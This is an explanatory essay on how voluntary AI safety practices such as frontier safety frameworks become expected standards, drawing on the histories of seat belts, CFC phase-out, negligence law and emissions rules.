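# How early adoption turns AI safety practices into expected standards

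## What makes a safety practice a de facto standard?

A safety practice is a repeatable step that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) takes to find, reduce or disclose risk. For example, developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, pay people to try to break it, and publish documents that describe its limits. Many safety practices began as one company's choice, when no law required them. Some have since spread so widely that customers, journalists and legislators expect them of every large developer.

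A practice is a de facto standard ("in fact", as opposed to "in law") when others expect it and its absence needs explaining, whether or not any law requires it. Unlike more formal standards, it needs no document or penalty. A legislature or regulator can write a standard into law and punish those who breach it. A standards body, such as the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) in the United States, can publish a technical specification, which stays voluntary until a law or contract makes it compulsory.

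The term "de facto standard" is most familiar from technology, where firms follow such standards largely to keep their products compatible. OpenAI's 2019 policy statement *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* gives the example of USB connectors. A manufacturer gains little by departing from the USB specification, because its plug would no longer fit most devices. But an AI developer that skips a month of safety testing gets to market a month earlier with a product that still runs, so the pressure to follow a safety practice has to come from other people.

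An early adopter is a company or jurisdiction that takes up a practice before anyone expects it, by choice or under an early rule. Its main contribution is demonstrated feasibility, meaning public evidence that a working organisation carries out the practice at a cost it can afford. The evidence has to be public because others can't cite a practice that a company keeps secret. Even public evidence has limits, since a small company may not be able to afford what a very large one can, and a laboratory prototype doesn't show whether a firm with deadlines and customers could do the same.

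### From one adopter to a requirement

A safety practice moves from a single company to a general obligation in four stages. First, one organisation adopts it, and second, others imitate it. Third, people outside those firms start to treat it as normal and question anyone who leaves it out. Fourth, a legislature or regulator requires it. The practice becomes a de facto standard at the third stage, which is the hardest to assign a date to because nobody signs or announces anything.

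Seat belts in American cars went through all four stages, though not smoothly. When Nash made belts standard equipment in 1949, customers cut them with razor blades, according to Time's *Autos*, a 1963 magazine report. Ford promoted belts in the mid-1950s but backed off when the public showed no interest. Both companies had shown that a factory could install belts, but that was not enough to advance the practice further.

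The next attempt took hold, as Kahane (2015) recounts in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a review for the US road safety regulator. Wisconsin required lap belts in the front seats of new cars in 1961, and by 1964 about half the states had laws on belts or their anchorages. American carmakers put front lap belts in all their new cars by 1964 or 1965. A federal standard took effect in January 1968, and its drafters started from recommended practices that SAE had already issued.

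These events do not fit neatly into the four stages. Wisconsin's requirement came before most carmakers had acted, so the state was an early adopter, and its law pressured manufacturers that might otherwise have waited. The dates alone do not show how much of the spread came from imitation and how much from state legislation.

A practice can stall at any stage, and it can also return to an earlier one, even after it has become law. For about fourteen months from September 1973, federal rules required carmakers to install an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), the public disliked the device, and Congress barred the regulator from relying on it.

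### Three tests of a de facto standard

No official date marks when a safety practice becomes expected, so expectation has to be measured indirectly. Three useful tests are how many of the relevant firms follow the practice, whether firms that do not follow it must explain why, and whether outsiders such as buyers, insurers, journalists and courts judge firms by it.

The number of firms that follow a practice depends on how one describes the practice. In 1963 every American car company offered seat belts as an option, as Time reported, at prices from $16.80 on a Ford to $21.50 on a Cadillac. Studebaker had only just become the first carmaker then in business to make them standard equipment. About 8 million of the 65.5 million cars on the road, or roughly one in eight, had belts. Every company would therefore count as following the practice if it meant offering belts, but few would if it meant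 fitting them to every car. The same problem arises in AI, where "tests its models before release" can describe anything from an afternoon of trial questions to months of work by specialists.

Evidence that a firm had to explain itself is harder to find, and for seat belts it is mostly indirect. In 1949 Nash had to justify its belts to customers who did not want them. By 1964 it was carmakers leaving belts out that had to justify their choice, since many states would not allow their cars to be sold. Something similar happened among beltmakers. One boasted that its belt would withstand 6,000 pounds of force, but tests showed it snapping in a collision at 15 miles an hour. Thirty-two leading firms joined a trade council that certified their belts to 4,000 pounds, and carmakers bought from well-established suppliers, so a beltmaker without a certificate presumably had to explain why it lacked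 one.

The clearest case of outsiders treating seat belt use as a standard is *Bentzler v. Braun*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 1967. Janet Bentzler, a passenger, was seriously injured in a collision while not wearing the belt at her seat. Two of the drivers involved, and their insurers, argued that the jury should have received instructions on her failure to wear it. Wisconsin law required belts in cars but did not require anyone to use them. The court still held that ordinary care includes a duty to use an available belt, "independent of any statutory mandate". Bentzler kept her damages because no witness had shown that a belt would have lessened her injuries. A year earlier, however, a Florida court had found no such duty.

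Few people met the standard that the Wisconsin ruling set. The court itself quoted figures showing that 30 percent of passenger cars had belts and that people used them half the time, which puts overall use at around 15 percent. So the tests can give different results. By 1967, fitting belts passed all three reasonably well, but wearing them passed only with some outsiders, whose opinion did little to change what motorists did. Kahane reports that belt use among drivers was 11 percent in surveys from 1979 to 1982, then rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 42 percent in 1987 as laws requiring belt use took effect in 29 states.

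When the tests disagree, the most important one is whether a firm has to explain why it lacks the practice, because that test is closest to the definition. A practice can be common out of habit, with nobody caring much if a firm drops it. A court or a journalist can also hold firms to a measure that hardly any of them have adopted.

### Feasible, widespread and adequate

Arguments about standards often conflate three claims that need different evidence. One working example is enough to show that a practice is feasible. Showing that it is widespread requires counting how many organizations use it. Neither kind of evidence shows whether the practice is adequate to the risk, which depends on how much harm remains when everybody follows it and whether that much harm is acceptable.

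Lap belts were feasible in American cars by 1949 and widespread in new ones by 1965. According to evidence Kahane assembled, they cut the risk of death for people in the front seats by 27 percent. The three-point belt, which adds a shoulder strap, cuts it by 45 percent. Volvo made three-point belts standard in Sweden in 1959 and in the United States in 1963. American carmakers therefore converged on the lap belt while a much better belt was already on sale in the same market. Three-point belts did not become standard in the front seats of new cars generally until the 1974 model year.

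The back seat is a worse case. As late as the 1987 model year, more than 90 percent of new cars and light trucks had lap-only belts in the outer rear seats. In cars, these belts saved lives overall, mainly by keeping people inside the vehicle when it rolled over. They had no net benefit in frontal crashes, because rear passengers who wore them suffered life-threatening abdominal injuries at three times the rate of unbelted passengers, which cancelled out the gains elsewhere. For people aged 55 or older, wearing the lap belt made a frontal crash more dangerous.

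Hardly anyone could have known this while the practice was spreading. Early studies estimated that lap belts prevented 35 to 78 percent of deaths or serious injuries. Those estimates were too high, partly because people who wore belts also drove more carefully, and partly because some uninjured people falsely said they had worn one. Federal investigators drew attention to the danger of rear lap belts in 1986. The full statistical evaluation appeared in 1999, more than thirty years after American carmakers started fitting the belts.

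Making a practice compulsory does not show that it is adequate. Federal rules required locks on the folding front seats of two-door cars, but when the regulator evaluated the locks, it found no measurable overall effect on deaths or injuries. A 2011 U.S. Supreme Court case concerned Thanh Williamson, who died in a crash while wearing a lap belt in a rear aisle seat of a Mazda minivan. Two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. Federal rules allowed either kind of belt in that seat. The Court held that the rules did not prevent the family from suing Mazda for installing the lap belt, but it did not decide whether that belt was adequate.

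### Why voluntary practice has mattered so much in AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places frontier models at the top of a wider class, foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many uses. Its examples from March 2025 came from eight companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. In a group that small, one company's change of policy noticeably changes the number that follow a practice.

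For most of the field's short history, AI safety practice consisted almost entirely of what these companies chose to do. OpenAI argued in 2019 that conventional regulation might work less well for AI than for other products, because the technology moves quickly and developers know far more about it than regulators do. It proposed shared industry norms as part of the answer, but expected law to play a role too. Developers have an interest in making that argument, but binding rules were slow to arrive. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, laws in California and South Korea came later, and a US executive order that had addressed foundation models was revoked after the change of administration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, judged it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements would affect companies'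 practices or the harms themselves.

Even where a law exists, what developers already do is likely to influence what it requires of them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act relies heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its broad requirements into specific duties, and gives industry a substantial role in shaping both.

Outside the law, enforcement is informal. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes self-regulation as a system in which participating companies set the standards, and compliance depends on reputation, contracts and pressure from other firms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is much more critical. Under the voluntary commitments it examined, AI companies define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own definition, and have no forum in which they must justify the result. If that is right, AI developers are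 under less pressure to explain a missing safety practice than carmakers were to explain missing seat belts. A carmaker that left out belts in 1964 faced state law, while an AI developer that drops a purely voluntary practice faces only questions from reporters, customers and perhaps its own staff, which it can decline to answer.

Frontier safety frameworks are also already widespread, but they have not been shown to be adequate. These documents set out how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. By late 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced one, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* called the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain. Outside checks on whether companies follow them remain limited, no standardised external audit exists, and the frameworks typically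 lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power. Kahane could measure the lap belt against decades of crash records, but no comparable record exists for the rare and severe harms that these frameworks mostly address, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. Showing that a framework is adequate will therefore be considerably harder than it was for the seat belt, which took more than thirty years.

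## Why does one company's adoption change what is expected of others?

One company's adoption of a safety practice can affect other companies in at least five ways. It weakens the claim that the practice is impossible, makes the practice easier to copy, lets outsiders compare companies, gives the adopter a reason to want a rule requiring it, and gives firms that are unsure what to do an example to follow.

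Several of these effects appear in the history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once widely used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the industry's position changed. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Producers resisted most limits for over a decade. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in production, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000.

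### Proof that it can be done

Companies that oppose a safety measure often argue that it is impossible or ruinously expensive. Outsiders struggle to check this because the companies hold most of the information. Once one company has carried out the measure, its rivals can still say that they in particular cannot, but they have to produce evidence about their own circumstances. If the adopter stays in business, outsiders also have a rough upper limit on the cost.

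Evidence from a single firm can quickly influence a regulator. In 1991 the California Air Resources Board was writing rules for cleaner-burning gasoline and relied on refiners to show which formulations were cost-effective. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) reports that in June the oil company Unocal presented internal research indicating that refiners could cut emissions fairly cheaply by changing certain properties of gasoline. In November the board adopted a standard that overlapped with key parts of Unocal's formulation.

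A company can sometimes change expectations just by announcing a plan. In March 1988 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, said it would stop making the chemicals. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called this an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. But nobody had yet proved a substitute viable in any major use, according to Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations and whose account appears in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). Parson argues that the threat of regulation prompted the crucial technical advances, which came after governments had agreed to the 50 percent cut in CFCs. So a rule can prompt a demonstration that a change is feasible, as well as result from one.

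People can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence at different times. In 1979 DuPont reported that substitutes for CFCs were possible in principle, but would need ten years of research and cost at least twice as much. Most people concluded that the prospects were poor. In 1986 the company repeated the message, having done no more research. This time, with some encouragement from environmental advocates and EPA officials, most people concluded that several years of work and a higher price would probably be enough.

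### Lower costs for those who follow

The first company to adopt a practice has to work out how to do it. If it publishes its methods, later adopters can skip much of that work. Suppliers that built a tool for the first customer can sell it to the next, and employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them. OpenAI pointed out in 2019 that making precautions cheaper and easier reduces the temptation to ignore them.

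CFC producers deliberately lowered one another's costs by jointly testing possible substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes two programmes they set up in late 1987 and early 1988 to test whether the substitutes were toxic or harmed the environment. Thirteen producers took part at the start. With a few exceptions, they did not share research on the products themselves, and they competed fiercely to bring them to market.

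They had a commercial reason to hold that research back. Puller modelled two competing firms and a regulator that could tighten or relax its standard after seeing what they had invented. The easier it was for each firm to copy the other's technology, the less both invested, and the regulator set a weaker standard in response. When copying was very easy, neither firm had any incentive to invest. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the equations and numbers chosen. Still, they suggest that publishing a practice freely can help it spread while weakening the incentive to develop a better one.

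### A comparison for outsiders

If every firm in an industry does the same thing, a customer or journalist has little basis for asking why one of them does not do more. Once one firm adopts a new safety practice, the obvious question is why the others have not, and they have to answer it.

In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as aerosol propellants. Other large consumer companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and federal agencies then proposed to phase out nonessential aerosol uses. Johnson Wax did not cause all of this, since Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols at around the same time and New York required labels on cans that contained them. But those labels were much more useful to shoppers when some cans, like Johnson Wax's, didn't carry them.

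Outsiders were already comparing AI companies' frontier safety frameworks when only four companies had published one. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which appeared at that point, cited several outside reviews, including a comparison of Anthropic's framework with OpenAI's by the nonprofit SaferAI. The rubric grades frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. One aim is to start a "race to the top", in which companies improve their frameworks because they have received poor grades or want to be seen as the best. However, the paper acknowledges that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively. Graders who have only the published document can judge a company's promises more easily than whether it keeps them.

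### When the adopter wants a rule

If a rule makes a practice compulsory, a company that already follows it has paid most of the cost, so the rule mainly burdens competitors that have not adopted it. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a large firm can profit from this, noting that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing.

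Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. For small changes, this happens when

(rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (rise in leader's average cost) > 1 + d / [(1 − s) × f]

Here s is the leader's market share, d measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and f measures how strongly the small firms expand when it rises. If the leader has half the market and d is half of f, the right-hand side equals 2. The leader then profits from any rule that adds more than twice as much to its rivals' costs as to its own. The required ratio is higher when buyers are more sensitive to price. It is also higher when the leader has most of the market, because the remaining firms are too small to move the price much.

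Unocal profited more directly. It had applied for a patent on its gasoline before it presented its research to the California board, and it did not tell the board about the application. Courts later ruled that it could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

DuPont's motives are harder to establish. It had two commercial reasons to favour a worldwide rule. First, the United States had restricted CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s while European producers kept selling them. By one estimate, American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the global market as a result, and another American-only rule could have done similar damage. Second, CFCs had become a poor business because prices had been flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the expertise to make them.

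In a September 1986 statement, DuPont supported an international limit on CFC emissions. It added that, with the right incentives, alternatives could be available in volume in about five years. Falkner credits the company with single-handedly breaking the industry's united opposition to international restrictions.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont backed regulation because it expected a competitive advantage from selling the substitutes, although they also give weight to the science and to the threat of stricter American rules. DuPont maintained that it had followed the science, and one of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 phase-out decision. In Grist, Parson rejects a cruder commercial explanation, that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and American negotiators pushed the treaty through to help it. Parson traces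 that story to a 1993 paper that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor.

The sequence of events suggests that DuPont had not long planned to profit from a ban. It had accepted something close to a freeze on emissions, but objected when negotiators moved towards a 50 percent cut. On 4 March 1988 its chair wrote to US senators that the science did not point to a need for dramatic reductions, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace. DuPont would have had little reason to send that letter if it had been counting on a ban to hurt its rivals. Within three weeks, after a scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced the phase-out. By 1991 its executives were encouraging the EPA to speed up the timetable. The theory of raising rivals' costs therefore explains DuPont's actions after the announcement better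 than its decision to phase out production.

DuPont could not control what followed. Congress taxed its windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes it had hoped to sell. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards instead of waiting for a DuPont product.

### Copying under uncertainty

A firm may also adopt a practice without closely weighing its costs and benefits. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a sociology article first published in 1983, identifies three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, such as governments or major customers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organisation that cannot tell what works may copy one that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members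 share training and carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to another.

AI developers have faced a lot of uncertainty. The grading rubric noted in 2024 that no universal standard defined an acceptable level of risk, so each developer set its own. All three pressures were probably at work in May that year, when 13 companies without a framework promised at a summit in Seoul to write one. Governments had convened the summit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had set out what a framework should contain, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published examples. It is unclear which of these mattered most.

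Firms that copy because they are uncertain do not need evidence that a practice works, so a weak practice can spread this way as easily as a strong one. They may also copy only the outward form of a practice. *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, describes organisations that adopt the expected structures to gain legitimacy but let their actual work differ from them. An AI developer could publish a framework with all the usual headings and hardly change how it tests its models.

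### How one firm can decide the outcome

If each adoption makes the next one easier, small differences between firms can have large consequences. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, shows this with an imaginary riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person will join. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, the first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows.

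Granovetter suggested applying the same reasoning to the spread of innovations, and it fits safety practices well. Suppose six firms are deciding whether to adopt one. Each would get some private benefit, v, such as fewer accidents or more trust from customers. The practice costs 12 at first. Each firm that adopts it adds 1 to the benefit for the others, because outsiders now expect more of them, and takes 1 off their cost, because they have more to copy. With n adopters so far, a firm adopts when

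v + n ≥ 12 − n, which is the same as v ≥ 12 − 2n

The first adopter therefore needs a private benefit of at least 12, the second needs 10, and the sixth needs only 2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much can depend on one firm.

| Private benefits of the six firms | What happens | Adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | Each adoption brings in the next firm | 6 |
| 11, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | No firm has the 12 needed to go first | 0 |
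| 12, 10, 6, 5, 4, 2 | The third adopter needs 8, but the highest remaining benefit is 6 | 2 |

The two industries differ by a single point in one firm's private benefit, but someone who saw only the results might conclude that the first industry cares about safety and the second does not. Granovetter similarly warns against inferring what people want from what a group ends up doing.

The kind of help that would work also differs between the second and third industries. In the second, a subsidy worth 1 to the leading firm would set off all six adoptions. The subsidy could then end, because each firm would have five other adopters around it. In the third, giving 2 extra points to the firm with a benefit of 6 would lead only that firm to adopt, because the next adopter would need a benefit of 6 and the highest among the remaining firms is 5. Cutting the cost by 2 for everyone, perhaps by publishing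 a free set of tests, would lead all four remaining firms to adopt.

The process can run backwards too. Suppose all six firms in the first industry have adopted the practice and the leader then drops it. The firm with a benefit of 2 now has only four other adopters and would need a benefit of 4 to continue, so it stops as well. The next firm then stops for the same reason, and eventually all of them have. This assumes that firms save the full cost by stopping, which they don't if they have already spent most of the money. OpenAI described similar spirals in 2019, in which gaining or losing trust leads one developer after another to start or stop cooperating on safety.

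Real decisions are less mechanical than in Granovetter's threshold model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with a small random element, so that people occasionally acted before reaching their threshold or failed to act after reaching it. Outcomes then depended less on whether one particular person was present, especially in large groups. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies, so chance is probably less likely to restart the spread of a stalled practice. The original model also counts every adopter equally. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity in the mid-1970s, and its change of position mattered far more than a small producer's would have.

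### Where the argument can fail

Small companies may be unable to afford the safety work that a large one can, partly because much of it costs the same however little a company sells. A $10 million annual testing programme would use 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual sales, but 20 percent at one with $50 million.

Small producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers from the CFC phase-out for this reason. Falkner reports that firms needed sizeable research budgets and a global presence to compete. DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. In 1990 developing countries obtained a fund to help with the transition, but richer countries refused to make technology licensing compulsory.

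Regulators may also respond unpredictably to such differences in cost. In one of Puller's simulations, the regulator relaxed the standard to keep the market competitive when one firm's compliance costs were moderately higher than the other's. When the gap was large, it set a strict standard that drove the higher-cost firm out of the market. When the gap was larger still, it did not regulate.

But small firms are not always at a disadvantage. Followers sometimes find a cheaper method than the leader's, as the electronics manufacturers did, and some practices are cheap from the start. Magic, an AI start-up far smaller than Google, published a safety framework in July 2024, two months after Google DeepMind. This shows that a small company can afford to write such a document, but not that it can afford all the testing and safeguards the document promises.

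A practice that is feasible at one level of risk may be infeasible at the next. Aerosol makers could replace CFCs fairly quickly because the technical barriers were low. Refrigeration was harder, partly because CFCs were both non-flammable and low in toxicity, and most alternatives involved some trade-off. Success with aerosols in the 1970s was therefore weak evidence that refrigerator makers could do the same.

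Frontier safety frameworks raise a similar problem because their safeguards become stricter as models become more dangerous. Typically, if a model's risk becomes too high, the company must stop developing or deploying it until it finds a way to make the model safe. A company that meets the requirements for its current models has shown that it can sustain those safeguards, but not that it could sustain much tighter security or a halt of several months. How much a halt would set the company back would depend heavily on how far competitors got in the meantime, and the company cannot learn that from safeguards that let it keep working.

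## How do courts and regulators turn existing practice into a duty?

American law lets injured people sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Judges and juries often look at what other firms did when they decide what was reasonable, so a company's failure to follow its rivals' safety practices can count against it. Regulators do something similar in advance when they base a limit on what existing plants or products achieve. Both courts and regulators have to decide whose practice to use as the benchmark.

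### Two tugs without working radios

The usual starting point is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three coal barges. On the night of 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale caught them the next day near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow leaked and sank on 10 March, after its crew had got off.

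A government station at Arlington, Virginia, broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. The evening forecast on 8 March warned of fresh to strong winds, but neither tug received it. Each had a radio that belonged to its master, and neither radio worked properly. Four other tugs, each with three loaded barges, had left Virginia the same afternoon and put in at the breakwater. Three of their masters testified that they had received forecasts by radio. Two of them also said that seeing other tugs turn in had influenced them.

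In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, held the tugs' owner at fault for not supplying working radios, and the appeals court agreed. But the two courts disagreed about how common the practice was because, as with seat belts, they described it differently. Coxe considered how many tugs carried radios, and concluded that their use was almost universal after one master testified that 90 percent of coastwise tugs had them. Hand, on appeal, considered how many owners supplied the radios, and found no general custom because "one line alone" equipped its tugs and the others left the matter to their crews.

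Without a custom to rely on, Hand had to assess the radio itself. A suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable if somebody maintained it. It brought warnings that a tug could get in no other way, and a tug with half a mile of heavy barges behind it could hardly manoeuvre once a storm broke. (Hand wrote that owners could "now" buy a set cheaply, four years after the storm. Coxe had found that radio was already nothing new in March 1928.)

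Hand's best-known remark is that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He added that some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone else omits them too. He did not need to go that far to decide the case, because some operators had thought radios necessary and he could say that "they were right, and the others too slack".

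That reasoning gives early adopters a lot of influence, but only under certain conditions. The radio was cheap, it worked, and it would probably have prevented this loss. The Montrose's master said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast. A court could easily have reached a different result if a radio had cost as much as a barge. The tugs' owner also did not bear the whole loss, because both barges had been unfit for sea and their owner recovered only half its damages.

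### What custom proves

Custom, meaning the precautions usual in an industry, counts more against a firm than in its favour. Departing from custom is evidence of fault, while following it is evidence of care but not a complete defence. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American cases and found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and rarely treat noncompliance as enough to prove negligence. They describe custom as setting the minimum a firm is expected to know, without limiting what it may be obliged to do.

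The difference makes sense given what custom can show. If many firms take a precaution, it is clearly feasible and a competent firm should know about it. If no firm takes it, the precaution may be useless, or every firm may be saving money at its customers' expense. A firm that departs from custom can still argue that its circumstances differ or that it did something equally safe. The injured person must also show that the missing precaution would have helped, and the argument about Janet Bentzler's seat belt failed on this point.

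Medicine is the main exception. Courts usually judge doctors by what competent members of the profession do, and rely on expert witnesses to describe it. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI developers will get similar deference, because AI engineers are not a licensed profession that disciplines its own members.

Even in medicine, the courts have helped to change customary practice. When Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895, many doctors at first regarded them as little more than a toy. In 1897, judges began to admit X-ray photographs as evidence in malpractice cases. Surgeons were then advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves, and the practice became standard.

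Once a legislature has written a practice into law, breaking that law can itself establish a lack of care if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Driving at night without headlights is the textbook example. But obeying the law does not usually protect a firm from a negligence claim. Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI companies want official standards partly for protection against lawsuits, and warn that standards rarely provide it unless a legislature expressly says so.

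### Can an AI safety framework be evidence of custom?

Lawyers disagree about how much weight the AI industry's existing practices should carry. An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. On that view, a developer that did no testing for dangerous capabilities would struggle to defend itself against a negligence claim, now that so many other developers have frameworks that describe such testing.

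Hurwitz and Lu expect custom to have less influence in AI cases. Custom is persuasive largely because it reflects long experience of what goes wrong, and AI companies haven't had time to gain much. They think courts will mostly hear about AI standards from expert witnesses, who will use them to explain what a competent developer could have done. Courts may also be wary of model cards and reports on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), because these look less like settled engineering practice than the specifications carmakers or toolmakers follow.

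Another difficulty is that a framework states only what one company intends to do. It is evidence of an industry custom only where several companies promise the same thing in reasonably precise terms. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve of them, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency. A plaintiff could probably show that publishing a framework is customary, but would find it much harder to show that any particular safeguard is. Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance officers, expects defendants to argue that no settled standard existed at the time.

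A company's safety framework may be more useful as evidence against the company that wrote it than against other companies. Courts sometimes treat a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence if the departure increased the risk. But Hurwitz and Lu note that publishing a policy does not automatically create a duty to strangers. Courts typically also look for evidence that somebody relied on the promise or that the company's conduct made matters worse.

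This gives companies a reason to promise little. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan favours negligence as the main basis for lawsuits over the most capable AI models, because it is flexible enough to cover their many uses. But Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, so wants government or independent experts to check developers' work in advance. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, worries instead that a duty of reasonable care could hamper innovation without making society much safer.

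Several recent cases raise these issues, though none has tested whether a published frontier safety framework is evidence of custom. The closest parallel to *The T.J. Hooper* concerns Grok, the chatbot made by xAI (now SpaceXAI). Users had made sexualised images of real people with it. In *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), a class action filed in January, the plaintiff alleges that the company abandoned industry-standard safeguards. She also alleges that those safeguards would have prevented the images, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (2026). The cargo owners in *The T.J. Hooper* likewise argued that radios were a normal precaution and would have worked.

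Lawyers in a second suit, filed in March, make a stronger claim about industry custom. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the firms bringing the suit, says xAI refused to use measures against child sexual abuse material that "every other major AI company" had adopted. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in July the plaintiffs added Stability AI, another image-generation company, as a defendant. If Stability AI counts as a major AI company, the plaintiffs may find it harder to argue that xAI was alone in refusing these measures.

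Other plaintiffs compare a company with its own plans. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week because it feared falling behind competitors. If the plaintiff can prove that, she may not need to show what other developers did.

In the case that has gone furthest, a Florida jury found against Tesla in August 2025 over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The plaintiffs mainly criticized the design for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for and for doing too little to keep them attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The judge had allowed Tesla to cite an SAE standard that defines levels of driving automation, under which the driver of a car like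 this one must supervise at all times. The jury still found against Tesla, perhaps because the standard classifies systems and does not specify how to keep a driver's attention. The judge left the award in place in February 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

Many cases will end before a court can say much about custom. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. A federal judge let her main claims go ahead in May 2025, but the parties had reportedly settled by January 2026. Hurwitz and Lu point out that early settlements slow the growth of case law, although companies may still change their practices to avoid being sued.

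### Whose performance sets the limit?

Regulators can enforce a general duty case by case, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done with data security, or set a specific limit in advance. If they base the limit on what firms already achieve, they need a reference rule to determine which firms' performance sets the requirement.

The US Clean Air Act contains some of the most explicit rules that base legal requirements on existing practice. Until 1990, the EPA had to set limits on hazardous air pollutants that protected health with an ample margin of safety. It regulated only seven in twenty years, partly because of disputes over what was safe. Congress then told the agency to start from what the cleanest plants were already doing.

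For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent, or by the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 plants. For new plants, it must at least match the best-controlled similar source. The EPA cannot relax these minimums to reduce costs, but it considers cost when deciding whether to set a stricter limit.

Suppose an industry has 50 plants. Six of them emit 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 units of a pollutant, and the other 44 emit 60 each, for a total of 2,730. Twelve percent of 50 is six, so the best-12-percent rule sets the limit at the average of the six cleanest plants. The table compares this rule with two alternatives, assuming that every plant above the limit cuts its emissions exactly to it and that the others do not change.

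| Reference rule | Limit | Plants that must cut | Total emissions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all plants | 54.6 | 44 | 2,492 (down 9%) |
| Average of the best 12 percent | 15 | 47 | 741 (down 73%) |
| Single best plant | 10 | 49 | 500 (down 82%) |

The same six demonstrations produce a limit of 54.6, 15 or 10, depending on the rule. An industry-wide average barely reflects what the leaders have shown to be possible. The best-12-percent rule requires even three of the six leaders to improve.

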